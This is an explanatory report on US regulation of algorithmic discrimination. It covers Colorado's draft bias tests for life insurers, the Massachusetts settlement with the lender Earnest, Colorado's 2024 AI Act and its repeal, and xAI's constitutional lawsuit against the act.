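The seven-point gap is far larger than chance would normally produce in groups of this size, so the insurer would have to investigate. The impact ratio, which is New York's measure, is 0.92, well above four-fifths. The reverse can also happen. Approval rates of 10% and 6% give a ratio of 0.60, but the four-point gap would not trigger further tests in Colorado.

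For premiums, the insurer would compare the annual price per $1,000 of cover. A statistically significant difference would lead to further testing if the group paid at least 5% more than the average for all policies. For example, if the average was $2.00 and Black customers paid $2.12, they would be paying 6% more.

Under the draft, an insurer that crossed either threshold would have to find the variables responsible. It would fit one regression with all its external and traditional variables and a second that added estimated race. For example, if a low credit score weighed heavily against applicants in the first regression but less heavily in the second, part of its apparent effect came from the overlap between credit scores and race. If the weight on any external variable differed between the two, that variable and the model using it would be considered unfairly discriminatory, and the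 insurer would have to correct the problem.

This last stage was the weakest part of the draft because it set no minimum size for the difference. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, noted that adding variables to a regression often changes the weights on existing ones. Almost any external variable could therefore have failed. The draft also left out the act's comparison with losses, so a variable could fail even if the higher premiums it produced matched higher death rates. The Academy also questioned why the initial tests did not control for health history, although that matters less in a test that only decides whether to look further.

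The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, proposed its own version in 2024, which let insurers choose how to infer race. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) supported this because an insurer could run several methods and consider the range of results. But an insurer that could report just one result would have a reason to pick the method that showed the smallest gap.

### Errors in inferred race

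Mistakes in estimating race usually make a disparity look smaller, because each group's measured rate includes some people from the other. Suppose that 90% and 83% in the example are the true approval rates, but a quarter of the people the insurer labels Black are white, and a tenth of those it labels white are Black. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets approved, the insurer would measure:

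- labelled white: 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 83% = 89.3%
- labelled Black: 0.75 × 83% + 0.25 × 90% = 84.75%

The measured gap is 4.55 points, so the insurer could stop testing even though the true gap is seven points. Errors can also exaggerate a disparity. If the method mistakes Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods for white, and those applicants have unusually high approval rates, the applicants still classified as Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole.

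The American Academy of Actuaries warned that results could also depend on whether an insurer used the 2010 or 2020 census, and on how it used probabilities to assign applicants to racial groups. An insurer might count an applicant with a 67% probability of being Black as Black, or as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. The draft called for yes-or-no race variables but gave no cut-off probability. For insurers with few Colorado applicants, a real disparity might not reach statistical significance.

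### What insurers have filed

The Colorado Division of Insurance never adopted its draft testing rule, which set 1 April 2024 as the deadline for the first test results. The Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) exempted life insurers from describing any testing in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but required it in later reports. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026 without that time limit on the waiver. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the Division adopts a testing rule for each type of insurance.

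*Department of Regulatory Agencies SMART Act Hearing* (2026), a presentation to Colorado legislators by the Division's parent department, records that life insurers had submitted their second annual governance reports and that car and health insurers made their first filings in early December 2025. It also says the programme "requires insurers to quantitatively test outcomes", which was premature because the Division had not specified a test.

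Work on testing seems to have shifted towards car insurance. In January 2025 the department told legislators that the Division was developing a method with life insurance experts. A year later it reported that selected car insurers had supplied pricing and underwriting data for a testing protocol, and that the industry had proposed its own framework. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) urged the Division to match car insurance premiums with claims for each type of cover, because premiums alone can't show unfair discrimination. Matching them this way would bring the test closer to the act's definition than the life insurance draft was.

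None of this has produced public findings. The department's presentation gives no results, and the act makes insurers' filings confidential. The Division may publish combined or anonymised data, but a consumer can't obtain an insurer's filing through an open-records request or use it in a private lawsuit. New York's audits are often incomplete, but the public can read the ones that employers post. In Colorado, outsiders can't tell whether the governance rules have led any insurer to find or correct a disparity.

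### Massachusetts and Earnest

On 10 July 2025, Earnest Operations, a private student lender, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the alleged violations, several of which involved the models Earnest used to approve and price loans.

One model used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults for a particular college. Two applicants with the same income and credit history could therefore receive different scores because of how other students at their colleges had repaid. The Attorney General alleged that, for one product, this variable was more likely to put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage than white applicants. Earnest also allegedly had a "knockout rule" that automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration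 status. Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting* reports that the rule applied to anyone without at least a green card.

The office also alleged that Earnest trained models on arbitrary human decisions, did not test them for disparate impact, and sent inaccurate notices to rejected applicants. An applicant given the wrong reason for a rejection can't correct the problem or recognise possible discrimination.

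Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting them, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC*. As a result, no court decided whether the college variable was unlawful. Earnest might have argued that the variable predicted repayment, and the state might have answered that an applicant's own record predicted repayment just as well.

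Earnest must stop using the college variable and the immigration rule, set up a governance structure for its models, maintain written policies for using AI lawfully, and report regularly to the Attorney General. It must also take steps to reduce the risk of unfair lending. The office's announcement doesn't specify a statistical test, a schedule or a threshold like Colorado's five points.

The case was based on the state's Consumer Protection Act and the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not on a special AI law, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*. The federal claim would be harder to bring now that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from its credit rules, so a similar case would rely more heavily on state law.

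A lender that tests its models may still not know when a result requires it to change them. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored fair-lending testing at the online lender Upstart, reported a deadlock over how to judge whether a less discriminatory model performs comparably to the existing one. Suppose an alternative raises approvals of Black applicants from 40% to 46%, while defaults among approved borrowers rise from 5.0% to 5.2%. The lender could reject the alternative as less accurate, while a civil-rights group could argue that the increase in defaults is trivial.

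### Easier to test than hiring

Insurance is easier to test than hiring. In Colorado, one regulator licenses insurers, can examine their models and can bar them from doing business. New York City's consumer agency lacks these powers over employers and often can't tell which of them use a covered tool. An insurer's inventory also identifies the model and version in use, while an employer may have a score that each recruiter treats differently.

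Insurers and lenders also record the results their models are built to predict. A missed payment or a claim is easier to measure than good work, which employers often judge by supervisors' ratings. But a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a life insurer may wait decades to learn whether it priced a policy correctly. Lending also lacks a single regulator, since federal agencies and state attorneys general share oversight.

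In Colorado, an insurer that buys a model from a vendor remains responsible for every governance requirement in Regulation 10-1-1, including producing any documents the Division requests. The insurer must also document how it selects and oversees its vendors. The vendor may send the requested documents directly to the Division, which could help it keep its methods secret from customers.

The same would apply if an insurer used a general-purpose model to turn credit or court records into an underwriting recommendation. The act defines an algorithm broadly, as a "computational or machine learning process that informs human decision making". The insurer would have to list the model, explain material changes and monitor its performance, even if the model provider controlled the updates. Neither the act nor the regulation places a duty on the provider, so the insurer would have to get the information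 it needs by contract.

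## Colorado's 2024 AI Act and its duty of reasonable care

Colorado's insurance law covered one industry, but in May 2024 the state passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in employment, lending, housing, health care and several other fields. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually known as the Colorado AI Act, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June and then repealed it in May 2026, so no company ever had to comply.

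### High-risk systems

Most of the act's duties applied only to "high-risk artificial intelligence systems", meaning those that, when deployed, made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident received any of the following, or on the cost or terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

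The Act defined a substantial factor as one that came from an AI system, helped in making the decision and could alter the outcome. This included any content, prediction or recommendation about a person that served as a basis for the decision.

Colorado's test was much broader than New York City's. A New York employer can argue that a score is exempt if it ties with a recruiter's rating for the largest weight. That score would have counted in Colorado because it could change who got an interview. A language model's summary of a résumé could also have counted if a recruiter relied on it to reject someone.

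The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of a protected characteristic, so it covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The protected characteristics included race, sex, age, disability and religion, as well as limited proficiency in English.

It's unclear whether "unlawful" meant that another statute had to forbid the treatment or impact. If it did, the act only required precautions against discrimination that was already illegal, and it's hard to see why the legislature listed English proficiency, which other discrimination laws seldom protect in its own right. A lender whose model marked down applicants for poor written English could have argued that the act didn't apply because no other law forbade this.

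The definition had an exception for companies that used a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. An employer could have used a model to find graduates of historically black colleges and invite them to apply. The exception did not clearly protect an employer that then gave those graduates extra points when choosing whom to hire. It was also an exception only to Colorado's law, so Title VII would still have applied. Other exceptions covered private clubs and companies that used a system solely to test themselves for discrimination.

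### What developers and deployers had to do

Developers and deployers both had to guard against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. The developer's duty was narrower because it covered only risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". The specific requirements also differed:

| Subject | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work | Evaluate the system and document its data, limits and safeguards | Run a risk-management programme, complete a yearly impact assessment and review each system yearly for discrimination |
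| Information for other companies | Give deployers and other developers the documents they need to use, monitor and assess the system | None |
| Public statement | List the types of high-risk system it offers and explain how it manages the risks | List the types it uses, explain how it manages the risks and describe the information it collects |
| After finding discrimination | Tell the attorney general and all known deployers and developers within 90 days | Tell the attorney general within 90 days |
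| People affected by decisions | No separate duty to explain decisions | Give notice before a decision, and reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal after an adverse one |

Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees bought software to score job applications. The vendor would have had to supply a summary of the kinds of data used to train the system, its known limitations, the vendor's tests for discrimination, and instructions for using and monitoring it. The company would have had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision and describe its purpose in plain language.

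If the company rejected an applicant, it would have had to tell her the main reasons, how the software contributed to the decision, what type of data it used and where the data came from. If the software had wrongly recorded a two-year gap in her employment, she could have corrected it. She could also have appealed, with human review if technically feasible.

These rights would have given a rejected applicant much more information than a New York notice does, but companies could still withhold trade secrets. A deployer that withheld information from a consumer had to say so and explain why, but a developer did not have to do the same for a deployer. The deployer might therefore not have known what was missing from the documents it received.

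### The impact assessment

A deployer, or a contractor working for it, had to assess each high-risk system at least once a year. It also had to do so within 90 days of a substantial modification becoming available. As far as the deployer knew or could reasonably find out, the assessment had to include:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- an analysis of any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
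- the categories of data that went into the system, and its outputs
- the categories of any data the deployer had used to customise it
- any metrics used to evaluate its performance and known limitations
- any measures to make its use transparent, such as telling consumers about it
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment, including oversight

After a substantial modification, the deployer also had to record how far its actual use matched the uses the developer had intended.

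None of this required a particular statistical test. An employer could have analysed the risk by describing its scoring criteria, without calculating selection rates for men and women. The act separately required a yearly review to ensure that the system was not causing discrimination. That would have been hard without comparing results by group, but the act did not specify which groups to compare, how large a gap mattered, or how to find out applicants' race and sex. Unlike New York, Colorado let deployers choose the method but expected them to reduce the risks they found.

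The attorney general could demand an assessment, and the deployer would have had 90 days to produce it, but assessments were exempt from the state's open-records law, so the public had no right to see them. A deployer had to keep its assessments for at least three years after it last used the system. It could write one assessment for several comparable systems, or reuse one written for another law if the two were reasonably similar.

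### Presumption, defence and exemptions

To address companies' worries about how they would prove "reasonable care", the act included a rebuttable presumption. In a suit by the attorney general, a court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had complied with the relevant section of the act and any rules the attorney general had issued. Read literally, this was circular, because that section also contained the duty of care. The sensible reading is that a company earned the presumption by meeting the section's specific requirements, such as the impact assessment and the notices.

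The attorney general could still have overcome the presumption with evidence. Suppose an employer had completed every required document, but its yearly review showed that its software passed women at half the rate of men for no job-related reason. If the employer kept using the software unchanged, the attorney general could have argued that it had failed to use reasonable care.

The act also gave companies a defence if they met two conditions. The company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to comply with both the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or else with another recognised framework that was at least as strict. The company had to prove that it met both conditions.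 A company that learned of a violation only when the attorney general contacted it probably could not have used the defence.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees did not need a risk-management programme, an impact assessment or a public statement. This exemption applied only if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and gave consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. They would still have owed reasonable care, notice, reasons and an appeal, although The Colorado Sun's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) described businesses of this size as exempt from the law.

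Insurers subject to Colorado's 2021 law on external data counted as fully compliant with the AI Act, even though the state had not adopted the bias tests the 2021 law required. Banks and credit unions also counted as compliant, but only if their regulators imposed equivalent rules that included regular audits for discrimination.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a job applicant could not sue under it. She could still bring a claim under Title VII or another law, and the employer could not have relied on the act's presumption or defence against that claim.

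### How far it reached model providers

The version of *Senate Bill 24-205* that Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced would have required the developer of a "general purpose artificial intelligence model" to adopt a copyright policy and summarise the model's training content in detail. The developer would also have had to tell deployers who planned to build on the model about its capabilities, limitations, design and training methods, and what it was designed to optimise for.

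Legislators removed those duties before passing the bill, but they also widened the definition of a high-risk system. The introduced version covered systems that a company had "specifically developed and marketed" for consequential decisions, or substantially modified for them. The final act defined high-risk systems by what they did when deployed. An ordinary chatbot would have been outside the first definition but could have come within the second once an employer used it to rank applicants.

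The act defined a developer as anyone doing business in Colorado who developed an AI system or "intentionally and substantially" modified one. A company that trained a large language model and sold access to it in Colorado would almost certainly have met this definition. It is less clear whether the company would have been the developer of a *high-risk* system when a vendor built hiring software on its model.

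The vendor clearly would have been a developer of a high-risk system. The model's provider might have argued that the finished software was the high-risk system and the model only one part of it. But if the model produced the score, its output was a substantial factor in the decision. The act also allowed for several developers of one system, since it required each to give documents to any "other developer". On balance, the act could have covered the provider, but a court might have disagreed.

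Even then, the provider's duty of care would have depended on the model's intended and contracted uses. A provider that advertised its model for screening applicants, or signed a contract for that purpose, could hardly have said the use was unintended. A provider whose terms prohibited using the model for hiring decisions would have had a good argument that it owed no duty of care for that use. It might still have had to describe the risks of the banned use, because the Act also required it to provide documents covering "reasonably foreseeable uses" and known inappropriate ones.

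A substantial modification was any deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A vendor that fine-tuned a general model on a company's past hiring decisions would probably have made one. An employer that instructed a model to mark down applicants with career gaps might also have made one, since the act did not require a change to alter the model itself. But nothing in the act transferred the original developer's duties to the company that modified the system, so that developer could have remained responsible for its own part.

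The provider's updates could count as modifications too. If a new version created a new risk, every deployer would have had 90 days to reassess the system. Changes from a system's continued learning after release were exempt, but only if the deployer had planned for them in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation included them.

One exclusion seemed aimed at products like ChatGPT. It covered technology that communicated with consumers in natural language to provide information, make recommendations and answer questions, if it was subject to an "accepted use policy" that prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. But the exclusion did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A chatbot that did neither was already outside the definition of a high-risk system, so the exclusion added almost nothing. For example, a chatbot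 that explained how mortgages work would not have needed a policy to fall outside the definition. If a loan officer used the same chatbot to decide whom to reject, the exclusion would no longer have applied.

Chatbot providers had one clear duty even without high-risk use, which was to ensure that consumers knew they were dealing with an AI system, unless this would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

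### Objections and replies

Rodriguez had hoped Colorado would not act alone. He worked with Connecticut state senator James Maroney on matching bills that other states could copy, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Connecticut's bill failed after the governor threatened a veto. Colorado's passed 28 to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House.

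Business groups complained about this process as well as the result. AFSA (2024), a lenders' trade association, and other organisations wrote in a joint letter that people in Colorado had to follow amendments in Connecticut to predict what would change in their own bill a week or two later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it through without adequately assessing its effects.

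Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024, "with reservations". He wrote that it created a "complex compliance regime", as Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reported, and that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation and competition. He also objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. Employment law has covered unintended effects since *Griggs* in 1971, so this was only partly new. The bigger change was that companies would have had to look for those effects before anybody complained.

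The Colorado Technology Association, which represented more than 300 companies, raised a practical objection to the right of appeal in a letter quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024). Consumers would not know whether discrimination had caused a decision, it said, so they could appeal any decision they disliked. An employer that used software to reject 1,950 of 2,000 applicants might have had to offer all 1,950 an appeal, even after filling the job. This is a real problem for hiring, but a much smaller one for a loan that the lender can still approve.

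The association also feared that the definition of AI was broad enough to cover all software. The definition was very broad, but most of the duties applied only to systems that influenced consequential decisions. Companies would have had to work out which of their systems did so, which could have taken considerable effort.

Labour and consumer groups considered the disclosures essential. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO labour federation, told legislators in 2025 that workers were already subject to AI and that companies "will not tell us" when or how they used it. The attorney general's office had testified in 2024 that the bill might have too few guardrails.

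Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised the act's weak enforcement, its exemption for small businesses and its protection of trade secrets. But he traced the act to model legislation written by Workday, which sells human-resources software, and thought it was as good as he could have hoped for given that origin. Workday said it had worked with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It welcomed the act as "a critical first step", so not all of the industry opposed it.

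### The failed amendment

Within a month of the signing, state leaders promised to revise the act. A legislative task force brought industry and consumer representatives together, but they found little common ground. In the last days of the 2025 session, Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25-318, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, to amend his own law. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general.

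The bill would have defined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing discrimination law, settling the uncertainty over the word "unlawful". It would also have limited impact assessments to systems whose output companies used without meaningful human involvement, and removed the right to appeal competitive decisions, such as an employer's choice of another applicant. In exchange, companies would have had to give consumers more detailed explanations, and impact assessments would have had to cover labour law, privacy and access for disabled people.

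The most important change for model providers exempted developers from their obligations if they offered a system with open model weights. The public had to be able to freely copy, modify and use these weights, the numerical parameters that determine the system's output, and the developer had to publish enough information for a skilled person to use them. The exemption appears to have applied even if the developer promoted the system for hiring or lending.

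From January 2027, other providers could have qualified either by not promoting the system for consequential decisions or by prohibiting that use in their contracts and terms of service. Those terms would also have had to make any customer that ignored the ban responsible for complying with the law. A provider could therefore have avoided a developer's duties by changing its terms, even if its customers broke them. It would still have had to tell consumers when they were interacting with AI.

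SB25-318 reached a Senate committee on 5 May 2025, about a week after its introduction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) records opposition from the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Bankers and two national technology groups wanted amendments, while the AFL-CIO was neutral. Forseth said that the industry had received 90% of what it wanted, but its members couldn't agree on how the state should regulate them.

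Some objections were to the amendments, not the original act. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association said that a change to the exemption for fraud detection would bring every approved or declined card payment within the law. After hearing the testimony, Rodriguez moved to shelve his own bill, and the committee agreed by five votes to two. Later that day, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and four other Democratic politicians asked the legislature to delay the act until January 2027, but legislators had too little time left to pass another bill.

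### The delay and repeal

Polis put the act on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. On the first day, a committee rejected a proposal to repeal the act and rely on existing consumer-protection law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). Negotiations over Rodriguez's new bill then stalled. GoWest, a credit-union association, reports in *Colorado Special Session Adjourns After Six Days* that all sides reluctantly agreed to change the bill so that it only delayed the act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the start date to 30 June 2026, and Polis signed it on 28 August.

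The delay gave the 2026 legislature and a working group convened by Polis another chance to find a compromise. Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original act would have taken effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group that opposed the cuts, reports that the new law removed the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, but kept some rights to notice, correction and human review. xAI, which makes the Grok models, had sued over the original act in April, but Rodriguez had been willing to give up the duty of care a year before that. He told CBS News that his 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive".

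### Preparation and cost

The Judicial Department's 2025–26 budget included funds to implement the act, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025). If the amendment had passed, the state could have taken back $60,661 and half a full-time post, because the amendment made clear that the probation service's computer systems were not high-risk. With shared costs such as employee insurance, the expected saving was $71,834 in the first year and $65,164 in the next. These are budgeted amounts and may differ from what the department spent, but they show that uncertainty about the definition of a high-risk system had a cost before the act took effect.

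Most other figures and warnings were predictions. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) said the act might increase state and local spending. Technology companies predicted lost jobs and investment, but Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology firm Honor, gave one of the strongest warnings about the 2025 amendment. Waller's figure of $275 million, from the same hearing, was for a year's credit-card fraud, not the cost of complying with the act.

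## The constitutional challenge to Colorado's law

xAI, the company that trains the Grok models, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser on 9 April 2026, less than three months before the 2024 act was due to take effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six constitutional claims: two about free speech, two about interstate commerce, one about vagueness and one about equal protection. xAI asked the federal district court in Colorado to declare the act unconstitutional and to stop Weiser enforcing it against the company. Governor Polis signed the repeal five weeks later, and no court has ruled on any of the claims.

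### Why xAI called itself a developer

The act didn't make clear whether a company that trains a general-purpose model was the developer of a high-risk system. xAI said it was such a developer, and it had a reason to read the act broadly, because a company can't challenge a law that poses no threat to it. xAI therefore had to allege that the act at least "arguably" prohibited its conduct. If Colorado had sued xAI for a penalty, the company would probably have argued that the act didn't apply.

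xAI said it was a developer because it had developed Grok and did business in Colorado, where it has customers but no office. It said Grok was a high-risk system because customers use it in consequential decisions. Recruiters can use Grok to screen and summarise résumés, and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. Companies in health care and legal services were already using Grok to help make decisions, and xAI expected more customers in lending, insurance and housing. Each violation could have cost it $20,000.

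xAI clearly did develop an AI system and do business in the state. Its argument that Grok was high-risk is strongest when a bank or hospital uses the model directly, because there is no vendor's product that could be the regulated system instead.

Under Colorado's law, a developer's duty of care covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses". xAI quoted this limit in one passage of its complaint and left it out of several others. The limit matters because xAI's terms differ by customer. Its consumer terms forbid high-stakes automated decisions about credit, education, employment, housing and insurance. Its business terms require customers to obey the law and not harm people, but don't expressly forbid such decisions.

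A recruiter who ranked applicants with the consumer app would therefore have broken xAI's terms, and xAI would probably have owed no duty of care for that use. The duty would probably have applied if a lender had bought Grok for underwriting. xAI could have reduced its exposure by adding the ban in its consumer terms to its business terms, but it would have had to turn away some of the customers it wanted.

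### How the act would have changed Grok

xAI claimed that reasonable care would have forced it to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok. It might have had to rebalance the training data, for example by adding "she worked as an engineer" to data that contained "he worked as an engineer". It might also have had to change its fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples and feedback, or add filters to block some answers. According to xAI, every way of meeting the duty would have altered the training data, the model's internal workings or the fine-tuning.

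xAI's own sources suggest otherwise. It cited research in which Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model for discrimination and tried to reduce it by changing the prompt. This requires no retraining, and a vendor or employer can do it too. A provider could also have tested its model, warned customers about the results and restricted certain uses by contract. The specific requirements that earned a developer the act's presumption of reasonable care did not include retraining a model.

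xAI pointed out that the documents had to describe the steps it had taken against discrimination, which implied that it had to take some. That is a fair reading. A provider that sold a model for screening applicants, knew it marked down women for no good reason and did nothing would have been at risk. But the act left the choice of steps to the provider.

### Free speech

xAI argued that training a model is a form of expression, because developers choose the data, decide which answers to reward and write standing instructions for the model. It gave the example of a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets. This developer could train a model to answer that the best basketball player is Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Denver's Nikola Jokić. xAI says it wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking", and one of its published instructions tells Grok not to avoid politically incorrect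 claims that are well substantiated.

The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects video games and the way social media companies select and arrange posts. xAI argued that the same protection covers its choices about Grok, so requiring it to change them would compel it to speak. xAI also argued that users have a right to receive Grok's unaltered answers. If a court agreed, it would probably apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. That test requires a state to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest.

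Colorado's best answer would have been that the act regulated decisions about jobs and loans, and that discrimination in those decisions is conduct even when it is carried out in words. In *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". A score used to decide who gets an interview is closer to that sign than to an expression of opinion.

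xAI also objected that the act singled out certain subjects, since it covered employment and housing but not protein folding or computer code. Title VII singles out employment too, and courts don't treat it as a restriction on speech for that reason. xAI's claim that the act favoured one viewpoint is also weaker than it looks. In some scenarios, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 2 favoured women and people who weren't white. The act protected everyone from unlawful discrimination by race or sex, so a provider would have had to guard against this as well.

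The speech claim is stronger for a general-purpose model than for a product that only scores résumés. A general-purpose model uses the same weights to produce a hiring score and an essay on immigration, so retraining it to change the score could also change the essay. If retraining were the only way to comply, the duty would affect speech unrelated to any consequential decision. A court would have needed evidence about whether prompts, warnings and limits on use were enough to comply without retraining. It would also have had to decide how far a model's output expresses its developer's views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about a social media company that relies on an AI tool to determine which posts are hateful.

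### Compelled disclosure

xAI's second speech claim concerned the documents for customers, the public statement and the reports to the attorney general. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state has more freedom to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. xAI argued that this rule applies only to misleading advertising. It also argued that any statement about algorithmic discrimination is controversial, since researchers use dozens of competing measures of fairness and disagree about which to choose.

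A list of known limitations sent to a customer resembles the instructions for any other product, and a company can report a test result without claiming that the test correctly defines fairness. The public statement would have been harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech. xAI also cited a 2025 decision by a federal court in Colorado that applied strict scrutiny to a law requiring disclosures about risks.

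xAI said Colorado could instead test the models itself and publish the results. The state could do this for models that are open to the public. But its tests wouldn't show what data a provider had used, or what the provider already knew about failures at other customers.

### Conduct outside Colorado

The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a resident who visits a clinic in another state, where a company with no Colorado office uses Grok in a medical decision. xAI, which developed Grok in California, could then have been liable under Colorado law.

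The Supreme Court made this kind of claim harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions. Nearly all the farms were in other states, but the Court held that a state law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects business elsewhere. The decision strongly supports applying Colorado's law to most of xAI's business in the state, such as a Denver employer's use of Grok to screen people in Denver. xAI noted that it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California. If being based in another state were enough to exempt them, most states could not regulate any of them.

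The clinic is a better example for xAI because *Ross* did not rule out challenges to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. In 2022 another federal appeals court ruled against a Minnesota law on bullion dealers that covered sales anywhere in the world to a Minnesota resident. A court could have protected xAI in cases like the clinic's and still let Colorado enforce the act within the state.

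The other commerce claim would have required the court to weigh the burden on interstate business against the local benefit. xAI called the benefit speculative, partly because existing statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes". But in its speech claim, it described the same statutes as bans on intentional discrimination and criticised the act for going further. Title VII does cover discriminatory outcomes, but unlike Colorado's act, it doesn't generally require companies to check for them before anyone complains.

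### Vague terms

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no standard for enforcing it. Courts demand more precision when a law affects speech. xAI objected to "reasonable care", "high-risk", "substantial factor" and several other terms. It asked whether one consumer's complaint would be a "credible report" of discrimination that the company had to pass on to the attorney general. It also asked whether "historical discrimination" included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants.

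"Reasonable care" is the weakest of these examples, because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for well over a century. xAI also said Grok was definitely a high-risk system, so it can't easily claim it didn't understand the term. Its question about credible reports is a stronger example. The attorney general could have answered it by making rules, but had not done so when xAI sued.

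xAI was also right that "substantial factor" covered some trivial uses. It imagined a judge asking an AI system for a spreadsheet of applicants' names, law schools and grades. The spreadsheet would have been content that served as a basis for a hiring decision, although it would hardly have introduced any bias. The act would have applied, but reasonable care for a spreadsheet would have required very little.

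### Equal protection and the Justice Department

The equal-protection claim concerned the act's exception for expanding a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity. xAI argued that this exception rewarded racial preferences. The company said it could either keep Grok as it was and risk penalties, or build an AI designed to increase diversity and be exempt.

xAI never really had that choice. The exception applied only when expanding the pool was the system's *sole* purpose, and a general-purpose model has many purposes. Nor did it require anyone to use race. Inviting more people to apply also differs from preferring some of them for the job.

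On 24 April, the United States joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado did not object. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join an equal-protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is important to the public. In a press release, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI Lawsuit*, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's act was unlawful both because it required companies to prevent unintended disparate impact and because it exempted some discrimination that promotes diversity.

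The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the reasoning behind the first argument. The argument is that a system's outputs will inevitably differ between groups, and a deployer that fears liability will adjust the system to remove the differences, even though no court has found them unlawful. The law would then push companies to treat groups differently, as "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". This argument mostly concerned deployers, although xAI had challenged only the duties of developers.

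The first of several replies from discrimination law is that a difference between groups isn't automatically unlawful, because an employer can justify the practice that causes it. If an employer can't justify a résumé filter's penalty for gaps in employment, it can drop the penalty for everybody, without scoring any applicant differently because of her sex.

The kind of calibration the department described is also already illegal in hiring. In 1991 Congress barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer therefore could not have used either practice to meet a duty under Colorado's law to prevent unlawful discrimination.

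In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court also upheld disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act while trying to limit the pressure on companies to balance by race. The Court warned that liability based on statistics alone could lead to quotas, and told lower courts to prefer race-neutral remedies.

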